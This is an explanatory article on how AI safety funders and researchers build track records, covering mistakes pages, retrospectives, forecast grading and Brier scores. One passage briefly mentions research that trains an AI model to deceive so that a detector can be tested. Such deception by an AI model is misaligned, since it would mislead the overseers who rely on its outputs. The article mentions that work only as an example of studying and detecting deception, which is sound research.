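# Mistake logs, retrospective reviews and track records in AI safety

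## What counts as a track record, and why is one hard to build in AI safety?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. People in the field often make judgements that nobody can check quickly, such as how fast AI will improve or which research deserves money. A track record is a person's or organization's past judgements and how each turned out. Four publishing practices provide material for a track record.

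A mistakes page is a public web page where an organization keeps a list of its own errors and what it did about them. GiveWell, which researches and funds global health programmes, has one with entries going back to 2006.

A retrospective is a written review of past work, by the people who did it or by an outsider. Research groups write retrospectives about projects, and funders write them about grants. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* describes a "lookback" as a review, usually done two to three years after a grant, that compares the grant's results with what staff expected when they made it.

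LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, holds an annual LessWrong Review. Its users nominate posts that are at least a year old, write reviews of them and vote on which ones still look important.

Some forecasters also publish lists of their past predictions with a grade for each. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the industry, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them in the next. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, graded the 2025 predictions from *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI development. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

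### Who would use a track record

A strategist here is anyone who chooses which AI safety work to fund or do, including grantmakers, heads of research groups and people picking a career. The sums involved are growing. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest funder in its table, at $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. Few strategists can investigate every question themselves, so they rely on other people's judgement. Track records would help them decide whose forecasts to plan around and whose recommendations to accept without redoing the work. Their own track records would also show them where their judgement tends to fail.

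Dylan Matthews, a former journalist who now works for Coefficient Giving, argued in Vox in 2015 that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, was drifting into speculation about AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he called that a mistake and said he now trusts the people who predicted transformative AI "much, much more", partly because two forecasters from that community, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, had been very accurate about AI in 2025. One reader, Henry, commented that he had seen no strong evidence that the community's safety work had reduced the risk, and that AI companies would probably have done much of it anyway for commercial reasons. Other readers disputed this. Predicting AI progress is a different skill from choosing useful safety work, and a track record is much easier to build for predictions.

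Publishing errors can also build trust without giving readers enough information to judge accuracy. It can serve as a costly signal, an act that is informative because it would hurt a less trustworthy actor more than a trustworthy one. GiveWell, for instance, especially tries to list mistakes that might make donors reconsider giving, and such a list would drive more donors away from an organization with worse mistakes to report.

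### Why feedback is scarce

A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but the outcome that matters most in AI safety, a catastrophe caused by AI, will happen once or never. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 10% and another puts it at 1%. A century without catastrophe is 90% likely if the first person is right and 99% likely if the second is, so it would be only weak evidence that the second person had judged the risk better.

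Smaller outcomes come more often, but it is hard to say who or what caused them. The essay *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* illustrates the difficulty with a deliberately simple model, in which AI companies spend on safety because harmful products bring lawsuits and regulation. They keep spending until another dollar on safety earns them no more than another dollar on making their systems more capable. If a safety researcher produces something a company would have paid for anyway, the counterfactual impact (the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that researcher) is close to zero, however good the work. The essay also suggests that even a clear success could count against a researcher, because visible accidents make companies and governments more careful, and preventing a small one may remove the pressure for a larger precaution.

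Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, is similarly unsure whether work on AI safety will help or harm. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he gives the example of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Such research might help, but it might also draw people away from an approach that would have worked better, or persuade a company that it has solved a problem when it has not. If the aim is to improve the very long-run future, Karnofsky puts the chance that a given piece of work does more good than harm at only slightly above 50%. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought 60% was reasonable for some technical work judged over the next few decades, and Karnofsky largely agreed that a narrower aim justifies more confidence.

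In the same interview, Karnofsky also says that feedback has become much better because many technical projects now have clear goals and researchers can tell whether they have met them. Both claims can be true. A team that trains an AI model to deceive, then builds a detector for deception, learns within weeks whether the detector works on that model. The experiment doesn't show whether the detector lowers the risk from later, more capable models.

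People therefore count proxies that should correlate with the real goal, commonly papers, citations and new hires. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, quotes forecasts that Open Philanthropy staff attached to grants across all the causes it funds. One gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by a set date. Another gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work "very good" after two years, and a third gave an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew. These are sensible things to ask about a grant, but a funder could predict them all correctly and still be wrong about whether the grant did any good.

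### Five tests of a usable record

In 2019 Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts that look ten or more years ahead, and Luke Muehlhauser went looking for old ones to grade. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reports that he learned little, and lists seven reasons why. Most of them apply equally to grants and research bets. Adapted to those cases, they suggest five tests:

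1. The forecaster fixed the claim in advance, in words precise enough to grade.
2. The publisher gives the denominator, meaning the full set of cases from which the reported successes or failures come.
3. Someone else can check the grade.
4. There is a baseline for comparison.
5. The judgements in the record resemble the ones the reader must now rely on.

To fix a claim in advance, a forecaster has to specify what would make it true as well as when. A 1977 forecast in Muehlhauser's collection, that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, can be checked against statistics. A 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 has dates but doesn't specify how accurate "reliable" is, so a generous grader could mark it true and a strict one could mark it false.

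The total number of judgements matters because almost anyone who makes enough of them will have some successes. The State of AI Report gives its full tally of 69 graded forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partly right and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes the funder's track record by summarising "our biggest wins", among them global health grants that saved over 100,000 lives. Even if every item on that list is accurate, readers can't work out a success rate without also knowing about the grants left off it.

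Readers can check a grade even when people grade their own judgements. The State of AI Report grades itself but publishes its reasons for each verdict, so a reader who disagrees can say where. Self-grading is harder to trust when only the grader has the facts. At Open Philanthropy, the person who wrote a prediction about a grant usually scored it too, because they were the one in touch with the grantee. Prieto warns that staff may have unintentionally read ambiguous cases in their own favour. Sometimes no one can establish the facts. Muehlhauser describes a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The two available sources for the actual number disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

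A baseline shows how hard the questions were. Without one, a forecaster can look excellent by answering only questions with near-certain outcomes. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, some of them subject experts and others "superforecasters", people with unusually good results in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to settle. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend.

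Investment firms face both problems, and their profession has a standard that addresses them. Under the rules of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, a firm's standard performance report must show its annual returns alongside a benchmark's for all years, starting with at least five and building up to ten. The firm may not join simulated results to real ones. Publishers of mistakes pages and prediction lists, by contrast, choose what to include.

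The requirement that past judgements resemble present ones is probably the hardest to meet in AI safety. The same tournament asked about risks up to 2100, and the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on those long-run risks. Short-run accuracy therefore did not indicate which side to believe about the long-run risks.

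A 2025 survey by AI Digest counts as a track record for a limited purpose. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results. The organizers asked 421 people eleven fixed questions, and the published tables cover all of them, including one that nobody could settle because OpenAI had dropped the risk category it referred to. The tables give the starting value, median forecast and outcome for each numerical question. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, the best AI score was 35% at the start, the median forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%. The median forecast missed by 20 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 47. A strategist who needs to know how soon AI systems will be skilled hackers can use this record, but it is much less useful for deciding which defence against them to fund.

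Another of the 1964 forecasts that Muehlhauser found can't be graded. It predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". He asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. The forecast doesn't specify, so there is no score to compare with a baseline.

### How to score forecasts that carry probabilities

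Many forecasters state a probability instead of a yes or no, and scoring those forecasts takes some arithmetic. Scoring works only for settled predictions, meaning those that someone has marked true or false based on a known outcome.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the share of predictions that come true. Of all the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Prieto imagines a market in which half of all stocks rise each month. Someone who says "50%" about every stock is perfectly calibrated but cannot make any money from those forecasts. That person lacks resolution, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

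The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a grantmaker makes four forecasts about a new research group:

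| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires a director by June | 0.9 | happened (1) | 0.01 |
| Publishes a paper within a year | 0.7 | happened (1) | 0.09 |
| Finds a second funder | 0.6 | did not happen (0) | 0.36 |
| Opens a second office | 0.2 | did not happen (0) | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.50, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of 0.125, half the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by saying 50% each time. Most of the total comes from the one forecast that gave the wrong outcome the higher probability. Four forecasts are far too few to judge calibration, since each probability appears only once.

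With more forecasts, the score splits into parts. If b is the share of all the events that happened, and the forecasts fall into groups that share a probability, then:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b)

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of that group that came true. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and b, the share of all events that came true. Say someone gives 80% to five events, of which four happen, and 20% to five others, of which one happens. The calibration error is 0. Half of the ten events happened, so b(1 − b) is 0.25. Each group's share is 0.3 away from one half, so resolution is 0.09 and the Brier score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. Someone who said 50% for all ten would also have a calibration error of 0, but their resolution would be 0 and their Brier score 0.25.

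Because of the last term, a Brier score should be compared with a baseline. If only one event in ten happens, a person who says "10%" every time scores 0.09 while knowing nothing about any particular case. That looks better than the 0.16 in the example above, which required distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The score also gives every forecast equal weight, regardless of its importance. A grantmaker could do well on dozens of questions about hires and offices but badly on the two or three that determined whether the grants were worth making.

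## What do public mistakes pages record, and what do they leave out?

In *Our Mistakes* (2022), Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, credits GiveWell's mistakes page as an inspiration. Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes towards animals and AI systems, also credits it.

### How GiveWell's page works

GiveWell keeps a public mistakes page because it expects the charities it funds to accept public discussion of their failures, and it expects the same of itself. It tries to list preventable mistakes that led it to change something and may have affected its decisions. It leaves out missteps that mainly hurt its own productivity or growth, and small research errors that it corrects as it goes. These rules favour mistakes with a clear lesson. A grant that looked sensible and then failed doesn't obviously qualify, since GiveWell may have been unable to prevent the failure,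 but GiveWell covers such grants in its lookbacks.

Each entry on GiveWell's mistakes page has a title with dates, an account of how GiveWell fell short, and a description of its response, usually with the date it posted that response. Later updates appear underneath, and in some of them GiveWell admits that it hasn't fully kept to a fix. In late 2009, for example, GiveWell misread a document from Village Enterprise, a charity to which it gave $125,000, and projected that 41% of the charity's spending would go on grants to small business groups. That figure also included mentoring, and the actual share for grants the following year was 20%. After finding the error in 2011, GiveWell planned to have a second employee check the source of important figures before publishing a page. In a 2016 update, it admitted that the check sometimes happened only after publication.

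### What the entries are about

The November 2025 version has 11 major issues and 32 smaller ones. Sorted by what mainly went wrong, they look like this:

| Type | Major | Smaller | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0 | 8 | Underestimating how many people would get mosquito nets without the programme |
| Grantmaking | 1 | 2 | Counting a funding gap twice, which added $100,000 to a recommended grant |
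| Communication and disclosure | 7 | 14 | Telling donors, wrongly, that a charity charged no fees on donations |
| Operations | 3 | 8 | Losing $4,600 by refunding a cryptocurrency donation to a scammer |

Some entries fit more than one row, so another reader might get slightly different counts. But communication would probably still come first, and no major issue is mainly an error of analysis.

GiveWell doesn't explain what makes an issue major. It gives that label to its use of donors' email addresses in 2020, in scrambled form, to find potential donors through Facebook without first letting the existing donors opt out. The mistake about mosquito nets is on the list of smaller issues. GiveWell had assumed, from trials about 30 years old, that only 5% of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would get nets from other sources. More recent evidence suggested 25% to 50% for children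 under three, which could lower the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness by 15% to 30%. The mistake about nets matters more to a donor choosing between charities. The ranking makes more sense given GiveWell's stated focus on issues that could affect people's impression of its work and how reliable it is.

Thirty of the 43 issues on GiveWell's mistakes page began in 2014 or earlier, and nine began between 2016 and 2022. The other four have no start date beyond "several years". GiveWell may have become more careful, stopped listing problems like the poor phone connections it recorded for 2007 to 2012, or not yet found its recent mistakes. The page doesn't give a total to compare the counts with, such as the number of recommendations GiveWell made in each period, so they can't show whether its error rate fell.

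One entry does record both a strategic forecast and its consequences. In late 2021 GiveWell expected to raise $1 billion a year by 2025. It corrected this forecast in mid-2022 and now calls it a "massive overestimate". Before the correction, it had told donors that it was holding on to money because it couldn't find enough good grants, and it had put much more effort into building its research team than its fundraising team. Many supporters continued to think that GiveWell had more money than it could spend, although it had found more good opportunities than it could fund.

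### The undisclosed promotion of 2007

In December 2007 GiveWell's two founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, posted comments on many blogs to publicize it. They gave only their first names and didn't mention that they worked there. In a smaller number of comments and emails they deliberately hid who they were.

GiveWell published a full disclosure and apology and told all its existing donors directly. Its board imposed penalties and published them with a recording of the board meeting. The board also began to supervise staff more closely, especially their public communications. GiveWell writes in the entry that the founders' actions "were wrong and rightly damaged GiveWell's reputation".

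The wording has become more critical over time. In the 2015 version, GiveWell wrote that the founders "did use our real first names", which sounds like a point in their favour. By March 2019 it had changed this to say that they had not used their full names or mentioned their connection to GiveWell. The entry gives evidence about the founders' honesty in 2007 and how the organization responded, but not about how well they chose charities.

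### The research that GiveWell didn't publish

A GiveWell entry about unpublished research is still open. In early 2016 GiveWell began reviewing the evidence on many health and development programmes to decide which deserved a closer look. Most of that work stayed in internal documents because staff preferred assessing more programmes to preparing old reviews for publication. GiveWell first listed this as a mistake in 2018. It called the private material "a substantial failure to be transparent", and noted that writing up research had sometimes changed its conclusions.

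In the March 2019 version, GiveWell blamed a shortage of publishing staff and planned a larger team. In a later version, it promised to make progress in 2020. (GiveWell now dates that promise to December 2018, but the March 2019 version doesn't contain it.) It posted no update in 2020. In the next update, in September 2023, GiveWell said it now expected to publish a page on every grant and had begun posting short notes on programmes it had dropped. In November 2025 it reported publishing 50 grant pages in eight months, more than in the whole of 2024. But 22 pages were still unpublished more than three months after GiveWell had approved the grants, including eight that were delayed by more than six months.

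GiveWell doubts that publishing the older research would have changed its recommendations. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the research. They would also need it to count all the programmes GiveWell considered, since it covers some that GiveWell didn't recommend.

GiveWell never fixed part of the original failure. The 2019 entry also covered unpublished reviews of individual charities, and GiveWell expected its larger team to clear the backlog. It later moved those reviews into a separate entry, dated 2017 to 2019, and decided not to publish them because they were out of date. An end date in a title therefore doesn't always mean that GiveWell fixed the problem. The entry on staff diversity was labeled "Ongoing" in 2019 and is now dated 2007 to 2014, although GiveWell still says it needs to improve on diversity.

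### Entries that disappeared

The 2015 version had 12 major issues and 32 smaller ones. By March 2019, 17 of those 44 had gone, including half of the major ones. Some were trivial, such as a website outage, but others were about how GiveWell's leaders had set priorities:

- In 2008 they put too much effort into marketing and too little into research.
- In 2010 they started a report on equality of opportunity in the United States, expecting it to take few resources. It took a great deal of time, and they concluded that it had little value for GiveWell's mission.
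- In 2011 they spent about three months on roughly ten charities, most of which seemed unlikely to earn a top rating, and so had too little time to look for better ones.

GiveWell's 2015 mistakes page opened with a promise to log "strategies we should have planned and executed differently". Its current rule against listing harm to productivity or growth would exclude most of the entries that have since been deleted. Readers would learn more about how well GiveWell's leaders choose what to work on from the deleted entries than from many that remain, though GiveWell may be right that donors no longer care how its staff spent their time in 2011. The current page links to older versions, so a patient reader can still find the deleted entries.

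GiveWell's mistakes page had 40 entries in April 2024. The three it has added since all came from one "red teaming" exercise, in which it deliberately looked for flaws in its research on its top charities. They are three of the eight research errors in the table above. The number of mistakes on a page therefore depends partly on how hard the organization has looked for them, and a short list could result from careful work or from a lack of checking.

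### What other pages leave out

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism from 2016 to 2020. The Centre runs conferences and an online forum for the effective altruism movement. Its *Mistakes we've made* page and Giving What We Can's mistakes page share much of their wording, including a warning that they mostly cover mistakes that affected outsiders. Neither organization tries to list all the ways its projects were inefficient. This is a large omission for a strategist, because choosing the wrong project often wastes an organization's time without visibly harming anyone outside it.

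Both pages still contain serious admissions. Giving What We Can recorded one large recurring donation inaccurately from 2014 to 2023, and the $96 million discrepancy distorted the donation total on its front page. The Centre lists several evaluations that it promised and never delivered. It committed more than once to a public assessment of EA Grants, which it ran from 2017 to 2020, but didn't publish one. It also promised a detailed review of a 2016 fellowship and now thinks too much time has passed for the review to be worthwhile. From these entries, readers can at least tell that part of the track record is missing. The Centre also links to a long 2022 outside critique of its work, and advises people to look at what it has produced "rather than just taking our word for things".

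Most of Sentience Institute's entries are small, such as a badly chosen book title, missing survey questions and too few notes from job interviews. A more interesting one, from 2022, is about its financial reserve. The institute had kept more than a year's expenses in case a major funder failed, and one did when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The reserve was more of a disadvantage than expected, because some of the donors who stepped in prioritized groups with less money left.

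Giving Green comes closest to what a strategist would want. In 2020 it recommended donating to the education fund of the Sunrise Movement, an American group of climate activists. It later concluded that the money it sent in 2020 and 2021 did less good than expected, and asked whether the recommendation had been a bad decision or a reasonable one with a bad result. Sunrise's earlier work seemed to have helped make climate a priority for Democratic politicians, which supported Giving Green's original reasoning. But a commenter had argued in January 2021 that Sunrise would have been a great bet four years earlier and no longer was. Giving Green came to agree, and accepts that readers could reasonably call its judgement a mistake. Giving Green was still grading itself, and nobody can measure exactly what Sunrise achieved, but readers can follow the reasoning and dispute it.

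Another of its entries describes a bias that could easily affect AI safety too. Giving Green started in 2019 by recommending carbon offsets, partly because their effects were easy to verify. In 2021, it compared offsets with political advocacy and estimated that the advocacy groups were about ten times as cost-effective.

Giving Green has also removed evidence that would help outsiders judge its choices. Until 2022 it published short assessments of many organizations it had considered but not recommended. Some of them complained that the write-ups could put donors off, so it took the assessments down and stopped publishing new ones. It acknowledges that this made it less transparent. As with GiveWell, outsiders cannot see all the decisions they would need to count to calculate an error rate.

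The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander keeps a *Mistakes* page on Astral Codex Ten to help readers assess his credibility. It has 57 numbered entries, the latest from December 2023. He includes only cases where he was fundamentally wrong about a major part of a post and someone convinced him of it. He therefore decides what counts as an error, and in one entry, on the regulation of a treatment for infants, he notes that commenters he trusts think he is still admitting too little.

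He also excludes failed predictions, with good reason, since a single miss doesn't show that the stated probability was wrong. Alexander makes the same point about fluvoxamine, a drug he had given a 60% chance of working against COVID. When later studies found that it didn't work, he recorded this but insisted that it "wasn't exactly a mistake". The exclusion means that readers can't tell from the list how his AI forecasts have done overall. The list does show that he graded one AI bet too early. He claimed to have won a three-year bet on image generation after only three months, then withdrew the claim because a survey found that people didn't think enough of the images matched their prompts.

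| Page | Latest update or entry | What it leaves out, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | November 2025 | Costs mainly to productivity or growth; small research errors |
| Giving Green | July 2025 | Nothing specified |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | January 2024 | Many inefficiencies; most mistakes that affected only staff; possibly some from its early years |
| Astral Codex Ten | December 2023 | Failed predictions; minor errors; mistakes in posts of links |
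| Giving What We Can | April 2023 | Many inefficiencies; most mistakes that didn't affect outsiders |
| Sentience Institute | 2022 | A few mistakes, to protect privacy |

### Which AI safety organizations keep one?

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and considers AI safety probably the most pressing problem of our time, has a long mistakes page called *Our mistakes*. The organization last updated the page in early 2023 and no longer maintains it. Staff now discuss mistakes internally and refer readers to the organization's periodic reviews. In an earlier introduction to the page, 80,000 Hours described the entries as a selection and "not exhaustive".

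Several of the recorded mistakes concern strategic judgements. From about 2017 to 2019, 80,000 Hours gave readers the impression that AI was the only long-term problem it cared about. In early 2020, a staff member informally polled several engaged readers, who thought the organisation valued AI careers, relative to other long-term priorities, two to five times as highly as its staff did. 80,000 Hours responded by giving other careers more prominence and discussing doubts about the focus on AI. In a July 2022 note, it said that its recent content had probably underemphasised AI. Both were failures to communicate its priorities, but they affected which careers readers considered.

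80,000 Hours also advised people in 2017 to aim for AI safety research before it had found out how strong they needed to be in computer science. Early the next year, leading people in the field suggested that candidates should be able to get into one of the top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours later relaxed this to the top ten, but was still unsure. It concluded that it should have investigated the question before giving the advice. In another entry, it expresses regret for presenting Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as a positive example of someone earning money to give it away. A court has since convicted him of fraud.

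The entry with the best evidence is about 80,000 Hours' own impact. In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours claimed credit for important career changes. Ajeya Cotra, one of the forecasters whose accuracy Matthews praised, contacted some of the people involved and asked in more detail what they would have done otherwise. Some of them described a much smaller role for 80,000 Hours than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated its impact on those changes by a factor of two. When 80,000 Hours went back over its records, five of the changes it had rated most highly no longer met its standard. The entry gives readers a rough idea of how far to discount similar claims that organizations grade themselves.

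One search for each organization found no standing mistakes page at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) or the Center on Long-Term Risk, but such brief searches could have missed one. The searches did not cover Rethink Priorities, GovAI, METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research or Lightcone, any of which may keep one.

The *Updates Archive* of CFAR, which has run workshops on reasoning, includes a March 2019 statement on the mistakes CFAR made in dealing with a community member whom several people had accused of abuse. The statement concerns people's safety at CFAR's events and in its community, not its research or strategy.

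MIRI, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, treats its largest change of mind as part of its history. Its founders started it in 2000 to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. By 2003 one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had realized that making such AI share human values would be a serious problem, and MIRI redirected most of its research to that problem. It now argues for stopping AI development until someone solves it. In a forum comment under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee called a large research effort from 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" because the idea might have been amazing, even though the effort produced essentially nothing. This is a blunter assessment of a strategic decision than most entries on the mistakes pages, but the employee made clear that it was a personal opinion and not MIRI's official position.

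## What do AI safety organizations report when they review their own work?

A retrospective covers a whole project, so a reader can compare the result with the original plan, which is hard to do from a mistakes page. AI safety organizations often write retrospectives when they close or need money, and these circumstances affect how much they can safely admit.

### Two closures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, with funding for three years. On its first website, FHI said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". It helped start the academic study of existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, and later the study of risks from advanced AI. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

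Anders Sandberg, one of the earliest researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), released its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), with the news of its closure. FHI grew to about 40 staff. He writes that Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million in 2018, but much of that went unspent because Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to process new hires and then, in 2020, froze hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In one case, staff had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant paid into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

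Sandberg also blames FHI, in three paragraphs on management failures headed "Where we failed". FHI didn't put enough effort into its relationship with the faculty, misjudged how people elsewhere in the university would take its messages, and kept an informal structure after it had outgrown one. He doesn't list there any research question that FHI got wrong or topic it should have dropped sooner. Elsewhere he concedes that some early work may have been done mainly to satisfy grants. FHI produced 40 journal papers and 43 articles and book chapters in roughly its first 20 months, so judging it by its output would have meant counting some work that its own staff thought less relevant.

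Sandberg came closer to identifying an intellectual failing in personal reflections that Pablo (2024) quoted in a forum thread about the report. He wrote that if FHI had a failure of ideas, it was probably that its members developed a shared model of the world and the future that needed more constant challenge. This matters more to a strategist than FHI's relationship with Oxford, since many people in AI safety still use concepts FHI developed. But Sandberg didn't say which parts of the shared model he now doubted.

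Former staff disagree about why FHI closed. In the thread Pablo started, Carrick Flynn, who had handled the 308 emails, wrote that "Oxford killed it". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had dealt with the faculty for four years while working at FHI, said the breakdown wasn't one-sided. He thought Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship was probably the largest single cause.

In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, published seven months after the closure, the journalist Tom Ough describes two events missing from Sandberg's history of the final years. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. In January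 2023, Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had sent in 1996. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. Bostrom told Ough that the university had said the email had nothing to do with the closure.

Cotton-Barratt's letter also shows how candour can harm an organization that is still running. He hoped it would help FHI improve, but it reached the faculty without his involvement, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back administratively by about a year. By 2024 FHI had no faculty relationship left to protect, so Sandberg could write about similar problems in public, but the lessons could only help other organizations. Sandberg still had former colleagues to consider, and he warns readers that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

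Coordinal Research was much smaller. Its founder wanted to build a platform for automated safety research, where a researcher could type a request such as "replicate this result with one change" and get back a report on the experiments. The founder expected AI to speed up research in general and wanted safety research to benefit first. Work began in late 2024. Coordinal raised $125,000 from an investor in 2025, went through two cofounder splits and wound down in 2026.

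The founder's postmortem covers strategy in more detail than FHI's report. Some of the causes it lists are personal: doing three jobs at once, building for too long without showing anyone, and being too proud to give funders the rough cost-effectiveness estimates they wanted. In February 2026 a friend tried the app and couldn't work out how to use it. Competition was another cause, as AI companies kept releasing tools that did what Coordinal's did. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made one of Coordinal's early systems redundant. The founder concluded that companies will build most tools of this kind anyway, faster than an outside group can. That is a warning to anyone thinking of funding a similar project, because it suggests that even if Coordinal had succeeded, it might have made little difference.

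Coordinal's result on RE-Bench is specific enough to compare with other groups' results. RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks from the evaluation group METR, on which a score of 1 matches a reference solution. With outliers removed, the average score of Coordinal's system rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, at a cost of about $30,000 in computing. The founder wishes this work had started six to ten months earlier, since funders respond to numbers like these. That may be right, but Coefficient Giving turned down a proposed $1 million budget after the scores had improved. The founder says it cited too little research experience.

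The founder wrote less openly about people, showing the account to both former cofounders before publishing it and choosing not to explain the splits. The founder was also considering what to do next, had recently applied for a job at METR, and might still revive the company. The account includes a long appendix on the technical skills the founder gained, which would be useful to a future employer. People who close an organization no longer need to protect it, but they usually still need jobs and references in the same small field.

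### A plan with yearly updates

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has reviewed his work around the end of most years since 2021. He studies abstractions, the simplified concepts (such as "tree" or "temperature") that a mind uses to summarize the world. He suspects that very different minds will arrive at many of the same abstractions. If he can explain mathematically why, he hopes to find those concepts inside an AI system and use them to give it a good goal.

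In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth made several claims that readers could check later. He gave the plan a better than 50% chance of working in time, and his median estimate was that AI would reach human level in 10 to 15 years. He expected that within about five years alignment research would have a workable paradigm, meaning an agreed set of questions and tools. He also hoped to demonstrate efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions in the first half of 2022.

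| End of | Odds | Misses and mistakes he reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Better than 50% that the plan works in time | None yet |
| 2022 | Slightly more optimistic | The algorithms "basically didn't happen"; he went to too many conferences |
| 2024 | Below 50% for a good outcome | Three to four months on an image editor that taught him little |
| 2025 | None given | None given |

In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth reported that his theory had advanced considerably faster than expected and its practical use slightly more slowly. He noted that this pattern can mean a theory is losing touch with reality, though he wasn't worried yet. Two years later he was still struggling with the practical side, so his warning may apply. He and his collaborator had built an image editor as a shortcut to testing the theory on a real product, and he called the project "a pretty major mistake".

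He also became less hopeful about the field. In 2022 he thought the paradigm was arriving ahead of schedule, and he gave a 40% chance that most alignment researchers would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks within one to two years. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope of a paradigm forming soon, and he lowered his odds as a result. The failed 40% forecast is weak evidence on its own, since most forecasts a well-calibrated person makes at 40% should fail. His change of mind about the paradigm is more informative, because his original plan depended on one forming. The five years he allowed run out around the end of 2026.

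The plan has also changed. Its second step was originally to build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), that step became looking through an AI's concepts for a suitable goal, so the odds in the table are not all for the same plan. Wentworth is also the only person grading his progress.

His latest review is the least useful for judging him. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth (2025) explains at length which problems remain and says that his main focus is finding the "next foothold", though he doesn't yet know what it will look like. He doesn't revisit his prediction from the year before, when his best guess was that the excitement about new reasoning models was overblown. If it was, he expected another AI winter, a slump in progress and investment, within a year or so, but none came. One commenter on the post thought Wentworth was making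 little progress compared with how close he had said he was, and another asked how his timelines had changed.

They could ask because the earlier posts had given odds and timelines. Nobody can tell from a one-off retrospective whether the author has stopped reporting something.

### Asking donors for money

At the end of 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It told donors that it had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024 and expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. For 2026 it projected $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. It did not tell donors what any past research project had cost.

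MIRI had also changed strategy. It described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. The start date is too early, because MIRI originally aimed to speed up AI. Since about 2022 it has concentrated on warning the public and policymakers. Most of the appeal was about recent achievements, such as a bestselling book by two of MIRI's leaders, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a draft international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, though MIRI said it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. The frankest statement about past research was an employee's comment on the failed research effort of 2020 and 2021, made only after a reader pressed for details.

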